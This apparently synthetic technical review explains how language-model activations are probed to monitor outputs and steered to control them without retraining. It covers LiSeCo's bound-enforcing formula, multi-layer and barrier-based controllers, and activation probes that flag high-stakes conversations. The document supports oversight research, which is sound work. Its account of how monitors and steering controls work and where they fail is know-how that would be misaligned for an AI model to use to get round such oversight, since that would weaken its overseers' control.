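# Monitoring and steering language model outputs without retraining the model

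## How activations can be read and changed while the weights stay fixed

A language model is a program that continues text using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which the model computes afresh for every text. Whoever runs the model can record the activations to check what it is about to write, and can edit them before the calculation continues to change what it writes, all without retraining. Researchers call reading the activations "probing" or "monitoring", and editing them "steering", "activation engineering" or "representation engineering". The aims are usually concrete, such as keeping the text non-toxic or in Spanish, or keeping a chatbot in its usual character.

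### From a token to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position, and the stream then passes through the layers one by one. Each layer makes two contributions. Its attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Both steps add to the stream and neither replaces it, as the compact form in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain:

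$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and every earlier layer's output, and it does no processing itself. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and steering depends on this. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, all the later layers receive it through the stream, just as they receive the outputs of earlier layers.

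The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

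$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

The software draws the next token from the model's output distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire text. Many probes therefore read the activation there.

### Four places to intervene

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) describes the model as a chain of functions, $f_T(\dots f_2(f_1(s)))$, where $s$ is the text so far and each $f$ is a layer. Prompting changes $s$, while fine-tuning changes the functions. Activation methods keep the functions fixed and change the vector that one layer passes to the next. Decoding methods edit the output probabilities after the whole chain has run.

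Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, and full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers. It keeps an original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning because the model computes with $W + BA$, although some authors say it leaves the backbone (the trained model itself) frozen, since training does not change $W$.

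The four places differ in the access they require. Prompting works through any chat window. Editing probabilities requires the logits, or at least the highest ones. Working with activations or weights requires the model itself, so outsiders can't do it when a company offers its model only as a service. An, Park and colleagues (2026) add in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* that activation methods require choosing a layer for each architecture and can harm fluency or reasoning, while a prompt may have no effect. They were arguing for a competing method that acts on the logits, but later experiments are relevant to both complaints.

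### Reading an activation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier whose input is an activation. The usual kind multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

To build a toxicity probe, a researcher runs labelled comments through the frozen model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $f(h)$ is near 1 for toxic comments and near 0 for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on comments that weren't used in the fitting. Fitting a probe takes little compute. Cheng and Amo Alonso fitted theirs on 24,000 comments in about two minutes per layer. Another kind of monitor is a second language model that reads the text rather than the activations.

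Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels, and that the model may not use that information when it picks the next word. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of finding an answer already present in the activation. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and see how well it does.

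The usual justification for relying on a weighted sum is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features (properties such as sentiment or grammatical gender) as directions in activation space. The classic example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a result close to "Paris". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. There are known counterexamples to the strong version, while the weak version claims so little that hardly anything could refute it.

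Another distinction matters more in practice. Lee and colleagues credit it to Park and colleagues, who separated the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. A third claim is that all the word pairs for a concept share one subspace. Monitoring requires only the measurement claim, while steering also requires the intervention claim. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) therefore bases the whole practice on the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the measurement claim further, into the assumption that a feature is stored linearly and the assumption that a linear reader can recover it.

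### Changing an activation with a steering vector

The simplest intervention adds a fixed vector to the residual stream during generation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ sets the direction of the change and the steering strength $\alpha$ sets its size. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the effect, and $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can obtain $v$ by taking the weights $w$ of a probe, by subtracting the average activations of one set of examples from those of another, or by searching for a useful vector with gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains the models.

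*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, a method that needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads them to equal length, runs the model on each, records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts the second set from the first. During generation, it multiplies the resulting vector by a strength, typically below 15, and adds it to the activations at chosen positions in the user's prompt. The vector needs no optimisation, but choosing the layer and strength still takes some trial and error.

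### Steering and control

Many papers use "steering" and "control" interchangeably. Cheng and Amo Alonso reserve "steering" for a push towards a goal with no guarantee of reaching it, and "control" for a mechanism that enforces a stated bound.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, and a toxicity probe has $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = -3$. The activation $h = (3, 2)$ gives a sum of 4 and so a score of 0.98. Adding $v = (-1, -2)$ once lowers the sum to $-1$ and the score to 0.27, which is still above a limit of 0.1. A strength of 1.24 just reaches the limit, and a strength of 2 lowers the score to about 0.002, well below it. A harmless activation, $h = (0, 0)$, already scores 0.05, but steering with a fixed strength of 1.24 shifts it just as far, for no benefit. A controller calculates the push that each activation needs, so it leaves this one unchanged.

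The limit in this example applies to the probe's score, but users care about the text, so the target range and the allowed region are different sets. The target range is the set of text scores that the user allows, such as toxicity below 0.1 according to a classifier that reads the finished text. The allowed region is the set of activations that the probe maps to that range. In the toy case, this region is everything on one side of a line. With both a lower and an upper limit, it would be a band between two parallel lines. A controller can guarantee that an activation ends up in the allowed region, but not that the text lands in the target range, because that depends on how well the probe's score tracks the text's score.

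### Measures

Accuracy, the share of cases that a detector labels correctly, can hide a near-total failure on one class. In a toxicity test by An and colleagues, plain prompting scored 50% accuracy but produced toxic text in only 0.5% of the cases where it was supposed to. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless conversations a day.

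Both figures depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector with an excellent AUROC may still produce too many false positives at the threshold its operator picks.

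Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

and a value of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Steering studies usually have a second model score the steered text and take a low value as a sign of fluency. The proxy is rough. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, scored couplets this way and got 334 for Shakespeare's own lines, against 44 for those of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019.

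### History, 2019 to 2023

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, an early ancestor of today's activation methods. PPLM paired a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters with a small attribute model, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters. Before each new token, it computed the gradient that would raise the attribute model's score and moved the stored attention activations of earlier tokens along it in 3 to 10 small steps. A second gradient kept the output close to the original model's, because without it the text drifted into nonsense. In the topic experiments, human annotators judged 46.9% of the passages to be on topic, against 11.1% for the unmodified model, and perplexity rose only from 39.9 to 43.6. PPLM was slow, however, taking 3.1 seconds per token on a larger GPT-2 that needed 0.06 seconds by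 itself, as Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) reported in *GeDi*.

The next methods changed the output probabilities instead. GeDi and FUDGE both multiply the model's probability for each candidate token by an estimate of how likely the text is to have the desired attribute if that token comes next. GeDi gets the estimate from a smaller language model that can write in both the wanted and the unwanted style, which cut the time to 0.095 seconds per token. FUDGE trains a predictor of whether the finished text will have the attribute. It met all the rules of metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of couplets, while PPLM met them in none. Yang and Klein suspected that PPLM's small classifiers could not extract rhyme and metre from GPT-2's last layer, a risk for any method that relies on a probe. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one model on non-toxic comments and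 another on toxic ones, then added a multiple of the difference between their logits to GPT-2's logits. This cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations from 52% to 13% and raised perplexity from 25 to 32. GeDi reached 22% in the same test, at a perplexity of 60. Activation addition, introduced in 2023, changes the activations again but needs neither gradients nor helper models. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page lists a forum post on steering GPT-2 this way from 13 May 2023, about three months before the paper by Turner and colleagues.

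### What each family must learn

Steering a model without changing its weights can still involve training other models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two helper models on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, their method still roughly matched GeDi. By contrast, An and colleagues only count how often each token occurs in labelled texts, then raise the logits of the tokens most typical of the wanted style.

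| Family | What someone must learn first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | An instruction to stay polite |
| Logit steering from word statistics | Token counts from labelled text, no training | An and colleagues |
| Steering from contrasting prompts | A difference between two activations, or an average of many such differences | Turner and colleagues |
| Probe-based monitoring and control | A probe, often one per layer | Cheng and Amo Alonso |
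| Optimised steering | A vector, by gradient descent | A new search for each goal |
| Guided decoding | An auxiliary network | Krause and colleagues; Yang and Klein; Liu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | New weights | Further training on polite replies |

The table leaves out what it took to produce the labels. Cheng and Amo Alonso scored their training comments with an existing neural toxicity classifier and fitted the probes to those scores. Each probe took two minutes to train, but it depends on that classifier, a much larger network that someone else had already trained, and can reproduce its mistakes.

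## Theory: keeping an activation inside an allowed region

The controller in the toxicity example calculated how far to push each activation and left harmless ones unchanged. Cheng and Amo Alonso turned this idea into a general method, Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo). They used only the geometry of a weighted sum to prove that the pushed activation always satisfies the bound.

### Defining the region

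LiSeCo starts from a scoring function, which is any procedure that gives a text a number, and from a target range between $\alpha^{\min}$ and $\alpha^{\max}$. Each layer $t$ under control gets its own probe. With $x$ for the activation and $W_t$ for the probe's weights, the probe computes

$$f_t(x) = \nu(W_t \cdot x)$$

where $\nu$ is a function that always rises with its input, such as the sigmoid. Training adjusts $W_t$ until the probe's outputs match the scores of the training texts as closely as possible. A comment that scores 0.3 should get about 0.3 from the probe. Landing on the right side of 0.5 isn't enough, because the user's bounds refer to the same scale.

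In symbols, the allowed region at layer $t$ is

$$\mathcal{X}_t = \{x : \alpha^{\min} \le f_t(x) \le \alpha^{\max}\}$$

Because $\nu$ always increases, it has an inverse, which converts bounds on the score into bounds on the weighted sum: $\nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\min}) \le W_t \cdot x \le \nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\max})$. For the sigmoid, $\nu^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The band in the toy example therefore becomes a slab between two flat boundaries.

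### The smallest push

Suppose an activation lies outside the slab. Many changes $\theta$ would bring it inside, and LiSeCo takes the shortest, on the assumption that a small change disturbs the rest of the model's behaviour least. Finding it takes two steps. Any $\theta$ splits into a part along $W$ and a part perpendicular to $W$. The perpendicular part leaves $W \cdot x$ as it was and only makes $\theta$ longer, so the best $\theta$ has no such part and must equal $kW$ for some number $k$. Setting the new weighted sum equal to the nearest bound gives $W \cdot x + k\|W\|^2 = \nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\max})$ for an activation that scores too high, and solving for $k$ gives

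$$\theta^* = \frac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\max}) - W \cdot x}{\|W\|^2}\, W$$

If an activation scores too low, $\alpha^{\min}$ replaces $\alpha^{\max}$ in the formula. If it is already inside the allowed region, $\theta^* = 0$. Cheng and Amo Alonso derive the same formula from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the general rules for optimisation under inequality constraints.

With $W = (3, 4)$, $x = (1, 0.5)$ and an upper limit of $p = 0.1$ on a sigmoid probe, the weighted sum is $3 + 2 = 5$, which gives a score of 0.993. The limit corresponds to a sum of $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.197$, so the sum has to fall by 7.197. Dividing $-7.197$ by $\|W\|^2 = 25$ gives $k = -0.288$, so the change $kW$ is about $(-0.864, -1.152)$. The new activation, $(0.136, -0.652)$, has a weighted sum of $-2.197$ and a score of 0.1. This change has length 1.44, while changing only the second number to reach the same score would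 require a change of 1.80.

Anyone implementing this should check the logarithm, because published versions of the formula differ. The appendix to the LiSeCo paper restates the theorem without the inverse on $\nu$. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) prints the term for the sigmoid as $\ln(1/\alpha - 1)$, which has the opposite sign and would leave the activation in the example above with a score of 0.9.

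The formula takes little compute because each layer needs only a weighted sum and a vector addition, with no gradients. In effect, it replaces the activation's component along $W$ with the value at the boundary. Activation capping does much the same with a threshold along a single direction.

Fixed-strength steering is optimal when the user limits the length of the push and wants the lowest possible score, without requiring the score to meet a set bound. The best push then has the maximum allowed length and points directly against $W$, whatever the activation. LiSeCo bounds the score but doesn't limit the length of the push, so an extreme activation can receive a very large one.

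### Many layers at once

A push at one layer changes what every later layer receives. Ideally a controller would choose all its pushes together:

$$\min_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T} \sum_t \|\theta_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha^{\min} \le \nu(W_t \cdot (x_t + \theta_t)) \le \alpha^{\max}, \quad x_{t+1} = \ell_{t+1}(x_t + \theta_t)$$

The last condition makes the problem hard to solve, because $\ell_{t+1}$ is an entire transformer layer and highly nonlinear. The textbook method, dynamic programming, solves the last layer first and works backwards, but it gives no closed-form solution here. A numerical search might find only a locally optimal set of pushes, and it would need gradients through the model at every generation step, which made PPLM slow. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore drop the link between layers. LiSeCo takes the activation arriving at layer $t$, applies the shortest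 push for that layer alone and passes the result on.

Correcting the activation layer by layer can disturb the model more than necessary. Suppose the activation is a single number, 2, that it must be at most 1 at each of two layers, and that the second layer triples its input. A controller that works layer by layer subtracts 1, the second layer turns the remaining 1 into 3, and the controller subtracts 2. The squared pushes add up to 5. A controller that accounts for the tripling in advance subtracts 1.5 at the first layer, the second layer turns the remaining 0.5 into 1.5, and the controller subtracts 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Both controllers meet the bounds at both layers, but the first disturbs the model twice as much by this measure.

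Cheng and Amo Alonso consider this acceptable because total length matters only as a proxy for similarity to the original model. Others have tried to restore planning across layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates the layers as a linear system whose coefficients vary from layer to layer. Standard control methods can plan across such a system, as in the tripling example, but the quality of the plan depends on how accurate the approximation is.

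### From the activation to the text

The theorem guarantees that, after the push, the probe at every controlled layer gives a score within the bounds. This holds for any prompt, even if the probe is inaccurate. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested this with narrow target ranges centred on values from 0.01 to 0.99, and the probe scores were within the requested range for every model and task. This confirms that the code works, but it is weak evidence about the method because the same probes defined the region and measured the result.

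For the text to obey the bound as well, more has to be true. Appendix C of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

$$f_t(x) = a\big(\ell_T(\cdots \ell_{t+1}(x))\big) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

Here $a$ is the scoring function and $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. The probe must give the same number as running the rest of the model and scoring the output. If it does so for every possible activation, keeping the activation in the allowed region keeps the output's score in the target range.

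Real probes fall well short of this condition. The right-hand side is computed through many nonlinear layers, whereas the probe is one weighted sum followed by a fixed curve. The two may still agree on activations from ordinary text, which the probe was trained on. But the condition covers every vector in the space, including those that no text would produce, and steering can move activations to such vectors. The condition also requires the probe to be free of error.

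A LiSeCo probe is trained to predict the score of the text the model has just processed, but the condition applies to the text the model will generate next. Toxic text usually continues in the same vein, so the first score is a reasonable but inexact guide to the second. A reply of 100 tokens also takes 100 passes through the layers, with a random draw after each, so even a perfect probe for one pass would leave the score of the whole reply uncertain. Cheng and Amo Alonso accept that their assumptions rarely hold in practice, so they measure how well the method works.

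### Tests on three models

The LiSeCo experiments used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B. The toxicity probes were trained on online comments, the sentiment probes on film reviews, tweets, and Yelp and Amazon reviews, and the language probes on 2,010 parallel English and Spanish sentences. On held-out examples, the probes in the middle layers reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity, a little over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. The probes need little training data; on Llama, a toxicity probe trained on 250 comments did not do much worse than one trained on 24,000.

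Cheng and Amo Alonso tested generation by giving each model the first ten words of a text and letting it write up to 100 tokens. For toxicity and sentiment, they chose harmless openings, half of which the unmodified model had continued in a toxic or negative way. Separate neural classifiers scored the results, so this test could have failed, unlike the check on probe scores.

Lower bounds produced fewer toxic or negative continuations, and the trend was monotonic for all three models and all three tasks. The bound can therefore adjust the output, but its value doesn't match the resulting share of toxic or negative texts. Only bounds near 0.01 and 0.99 made that share clearly different from the unsteered share, and even they never removed toxicity or negativity entirely. In the language task, however, the output ranged from almost all Spanish to almost all English.

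Steering moved sentiment over a wider range than toxicity, although the toxicity probes were more accurate. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well steering along the same direction will work. This fits the warning from Ferrando and colleagues that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

Results from controlling different sets of layers support this. When LiSeCo controlled only the last layer, the guarantee held at the point closest to the output, but the average probability that the text was Spanish was 0.40 for Llama, 0.45 for Gemma and 0.42 for Mistral. With control at every layer from the eighth onwards, it rose to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.99. Also controlling the first layers added little and made two of the models less fluent, with perplexity rising from 11.0 to 21.5 for Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 for Mistral. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave the early layers alone because,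 they suggest, those layers are still building a representation of the input.

LiSeCo did best of the methods compared at switching from English to Spanish, with near-perfect success and the lowest perplexity. For negative sentiment, it roughly matched AcT, a method that shifts activations with a learned linear map, and beat both activation addition and a written instruction. On toxicity, it was competitive with the other methods. Its clearest advantage was that it barely changed the scores and perplexity of continuations that would have been harmless anyway, while the other methods, which act on every text, made some of these continuations less fluent.

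LiSeCo worked less well on text that already had the unwanted property. Given an English opening, Llama and Mistral usually switched to Spanish at once, but Gemma wrote several more English words first. The LiSeCo paper therefore recommends using the method to prevent an unwanted property rather than to correct text that already has it.

They also tried the English-to-Spanish probes on kinds of text that were not in the training data, with 100 openings of each kind. The figures are the language classifier's average probabilities of Spanish.

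| Opening text | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral barely changed except on code, where they wrote the comments in Spanish. Gemma fell from 0.913 to 0.287. The theorem held in all these runs, since the controller forces the probe's score into the range whatever the input, so Gemma's drop came entirely from a mismatch between the probe's score and the text. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead, which the probe was not trained to exclude because it was trained only to tell English from Spanish.

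### Eight models and four languages

Michaelov and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale. Their models read a short story in one language and had to write the final sentence in another, with no instruction to switch. A sentence counted as a success only if it was in the target language, was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and was well formed according to a simple word-sequence model. They preferred this model to a neural judge because neural models tend to rate repetitive text too highly.

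They also give a reason why the shortest push should preserve meaning. Under the semantic hub hypothesis, a sentence lies closer in activation space to its translation than to unrelated sentences in the other language, so the nearest point on the Spanish side should keep roughly the same content. This motivates the approach but does not prove that it preserves meaning, because the nearest point on a flat boundary may not be the activation of any real Spanish sentence.

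Michaelov and colleagues compared LiSeCo with difference-in-means steering, which adds the difference between two languages' average activations, across eight models and all twelve directions between English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. LiSeCo did better on five models, tied on one and did worse on two, EuroLLM and Gemma 3. Difference-in-means required picking the best layer for each model, while a single LiSeCo setting worked for all eight. On EuroLLM, LiSeCo succeeded only when switching to English or from English to Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the probe may separate the languages accurately along a direction that does not causally affect the output language, or that the region on the far side of the boundary may also contain the model's other languages, as Gemma-2's French and Portuguese would suggest.

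That single setting was a bound of $10^{-8}$. Taken literally, it allows a one in a hundred million chance that the text is in the wrong language, according to probes fitted on 997 pairs of sentences. No probe could learn such small odds from so little data. Lowering the bound from 0.1 to $10^{-8}$ moves the required weighted sum in the formula from $-2.2$ to $-18.4$, and at that value the bound is in effect a steering strength. LiSeCo still adapts each push to the activation, but users can't treat the bound as a real limit on the probability that the text is in the wrong language.

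### Testing the linear assumption

LiSeCo depends on both the measurement and intervention claims of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues against the intervention claim. He takes two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of that feature. The second, "composition as addition", is that the sum of two feature vectors represents both features together.

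Hewitt found counterexamples to both in ordinary language models. Using gradient descent, he trained one vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write in a negative tone. If intensity were scaling, a stronger push should have made the text more negative, but it switched the model to another task. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

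This matters for LiSeCo because its pushes vary in length. The probe's score changes steadily along the direction $W$ by construction, but the text will change steadily only if the later layers also respond steadily, and Hewitt's first vector shows that they don't always. This is also a direct reason to doubt the condition in Appendix C, which requires a simple formula to predict the model's response at every distance.

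Hewitt's result shows that such directions exist, though he had to search for them. It does not show how often a direction taken from a toxicity probe behaves this way. The LiSeCo experiments are better evidence on this question, and in them the output changed monotonically with the bound for all three properties. Hewitt expects the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and with fewer unwanted effects. He leaves open that someone could define naturalness in a way that rules out his examples.

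He writes that adding vectors and linear probes both work well, that high-level concepts are often easy to read out, and that some directions may be truly linear. He therefore doesn't rule out the weak version of the hypothesis, but he rejects linearity as a premise for safety work. He wants practitioners to choose methods by how well they perform in strong evaluations. By that standard, LiSeCo should be judged more by its measured results than by its theorem.

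Two other studies reach similar conclusions. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that the same vector can succeed on one input and fail on another. Gao proposes that the outcome also depends on where the activation lies in the plane perpendicular to the main direction, which LiSeCo's formula does not include. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors with the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods on Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among a vector's top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Either the dictionary or the vectors could be responsible for the mismatch, but a vector's effect on behaviour is not enough to show that it encodes the concept.

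### Curved regions and several bounds

If a flat boundary fits poorly, the obvious remedy is a curved one. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, describe the region with a barrier function $g(x)$, a tool from control theory that is positive or zero at allowed activations and negative elsewhere. They treat steering as gradual movement along a path, which a differential equation describes:

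$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = v(x)$$

The variable $\tau$ measures how much steering the method has applied, not how far the text has progressed. Ordinary activation addition is the crudest way to solve this equation, taking one large step in the initial direction. ODESteer takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each. If every step raises $g$, that is if $\nabla g(x) \cdot v(x) > 0$, then an activation that has entered the region cannot leave it through further steering. Control theorists call this forward invariance. Setting $v = \nabla g$ satisfies the inequality wherever the gradient isn't zero.

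Older methods are special cases. For a linear probe, $g$ is $W \cdot x$ plus a constant, whose gradient is $W$ everywhere, so the steering direction is the same for every activation. If two groups of activations form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal width, the gradient of the log-ratio of their densities points along the difference between their averages, which gives difference-in-means steering.

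ODESteer fits the same log-ratio with polynomial terms, so its steering direction can depend on the activation. For example, if the allowed region is the inside of the unit circle, where $g(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is positive, an activation at $(2, 0)$ has to move left and one at $(-2, 0)$ has to move right. No fixed vector can do both, but the gradient of $g$ points towards the centre from either side.

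Zhao and colleagues also state that any path will eventually enter the region, although they describe their version of the theorem as simplified. However, $g$ could keep rising by ever smaller amounts and never reach zero. A method that stops after a set amount of steering could also stop short of the boundary, whereas LiSeCo's formula moves the activation to the boundary in a single step.

Users may also want several bounds at once, for instance on toxicity and on private information. With linear probes, each bound cuts off one side of the space, and the allowed region is what remains. Applying LiSeCo's formula to one probe after another can fail. Suppose the bounds are $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 \le x_1$, and the activation is $(1, 2)$. The first push moves it to $(0, 2)$. The second moves it to $(1, 1)$, which breaks the first bound again. The nearest point that satisfies both is $(0, 0)$, and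 finding it requires solving for the two bounds together. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, SaP, that does this for linear bounds by running gradient descent during generation.

BarrierSteer replaces the linear probes with small neural networks $g_1, \dots, g_K$ and merges them into one smooth barrier:

$$G(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, g_k(x)}$$

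$G$ is never larger than the smallest $g_k$, so $G(x) \ge 0$ ensures that every bound holds. Near the edges of the allowed region, the controller can act even when no bound is broken. For example, with $\kappa = 100$ and two barriers that both equal 0.005, $G$ is about $-0.002$, which triggers a correction. A single barrier also has a closed-form correction, so BarrierSteer needs no search during generation.

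Tran and colleagues' guarantee is looser than LiSeCo's. When an activation is outside the allowed region, the correction must, to a first approximation, raise the barrier's value from one token to the next by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortfall. Their main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so the rule requires only 1% of the shortfall to close per token. The proof also assumes that a straight-line approximation describes how the activation moves between neighbouring tokens. They claim the guarantee only for activations, and only if the learned barriers capture what "unsafe" means in the text.

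## Detection experiments: what probes can read from activations

Detection experiments test whether a classifier can detect toxic, false or dangerous text from a model's activations. LiSeCo and BarrierSteer both depend on this. In these experiments, the researchers do not change the activations.

### Building a monitor

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, for example when a user asks for medical or investment advice. Their main probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's 80-layer model.

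McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write labelled examples. When they simply asked for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, GPT-4o overused a few telltale words, and a probe could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. They therefore asked first for a range of situations and then for messages that a user might write in each, in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and they discarded messages that it rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also trained a classifier based only on which words occur in a message, and used it to remove messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Because they filtered the test data by rating too, the tests lack borderline conversations, and the probes would probably do worse on ordinary traffic.

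To choose which layer to probe, the researchers compared layers by five-fold cross-validation. They trained a probe on four fifths of the training data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then slowly fell. They used layer 31, which had done best in an earlier round.

A conversation may have hundreds of tokens, each with its own activation, but the monitor has to give one score. Pooling is the rule for combining information from the tokens into that score. Suppose the probe's weighted sums for four tokens are $-2$, $-2$, $6$ and $-2$, so only the third looks alarming.

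| Pooling rule | How it combines the token scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Plain average | 0 |
| Last token | Final score only | −2 |
| Maximum | Highest score only | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens (2 here, 40 in the experiments) | 2 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | Average that gives high scores more weight | 3.0 |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | Depends on the weights |

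The attention rule learns two vectors. One, $\theta_v$, scores each token's activation $a_s$, and the other, $\theta_q$, decides how much that score counts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s w_s\,(\theta_v \cdot a_s), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot a_s}}{\sum_r e^{\theta_q \cdot a_r}}$$

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them, while probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. The last position can attend to the whole conversation, but the model uses its activations to predict the next word, so they need not contain the evidence about the stakes. Max pooling did well mainly on medical dialogues, perhaps because single words more often indicate the stakes in them.

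The probe's weights can be fitted by training a linear classifier or by taking a difference between averages. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a third option, the recursive feature machine.

The last step is to set the threshold. Choosing it on the test data would overstate the monitor's performance. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues try 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 on separate validation data. For each one, they multiply the share of positive cases that the probe flags by the share of negative cases that it passes. They then use the threshold with the highest product, unchanged, on the test data.

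### Recursive feature machines

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) allowed the classifier to be nonlinear and combined all the layers instead of picking one. *Science* published a later version in February 2026, but the method and figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

At each layer, they record the last-token activation $x_i$ of every training prompt and give it a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. They then fit a kernel predictor, which judges a new activation $z$ by its similarity to the training activations:

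$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, K_M(z, x_i), \qquad K_M(z, x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{(z-x)^\top M\,(z-x)}\right)$$

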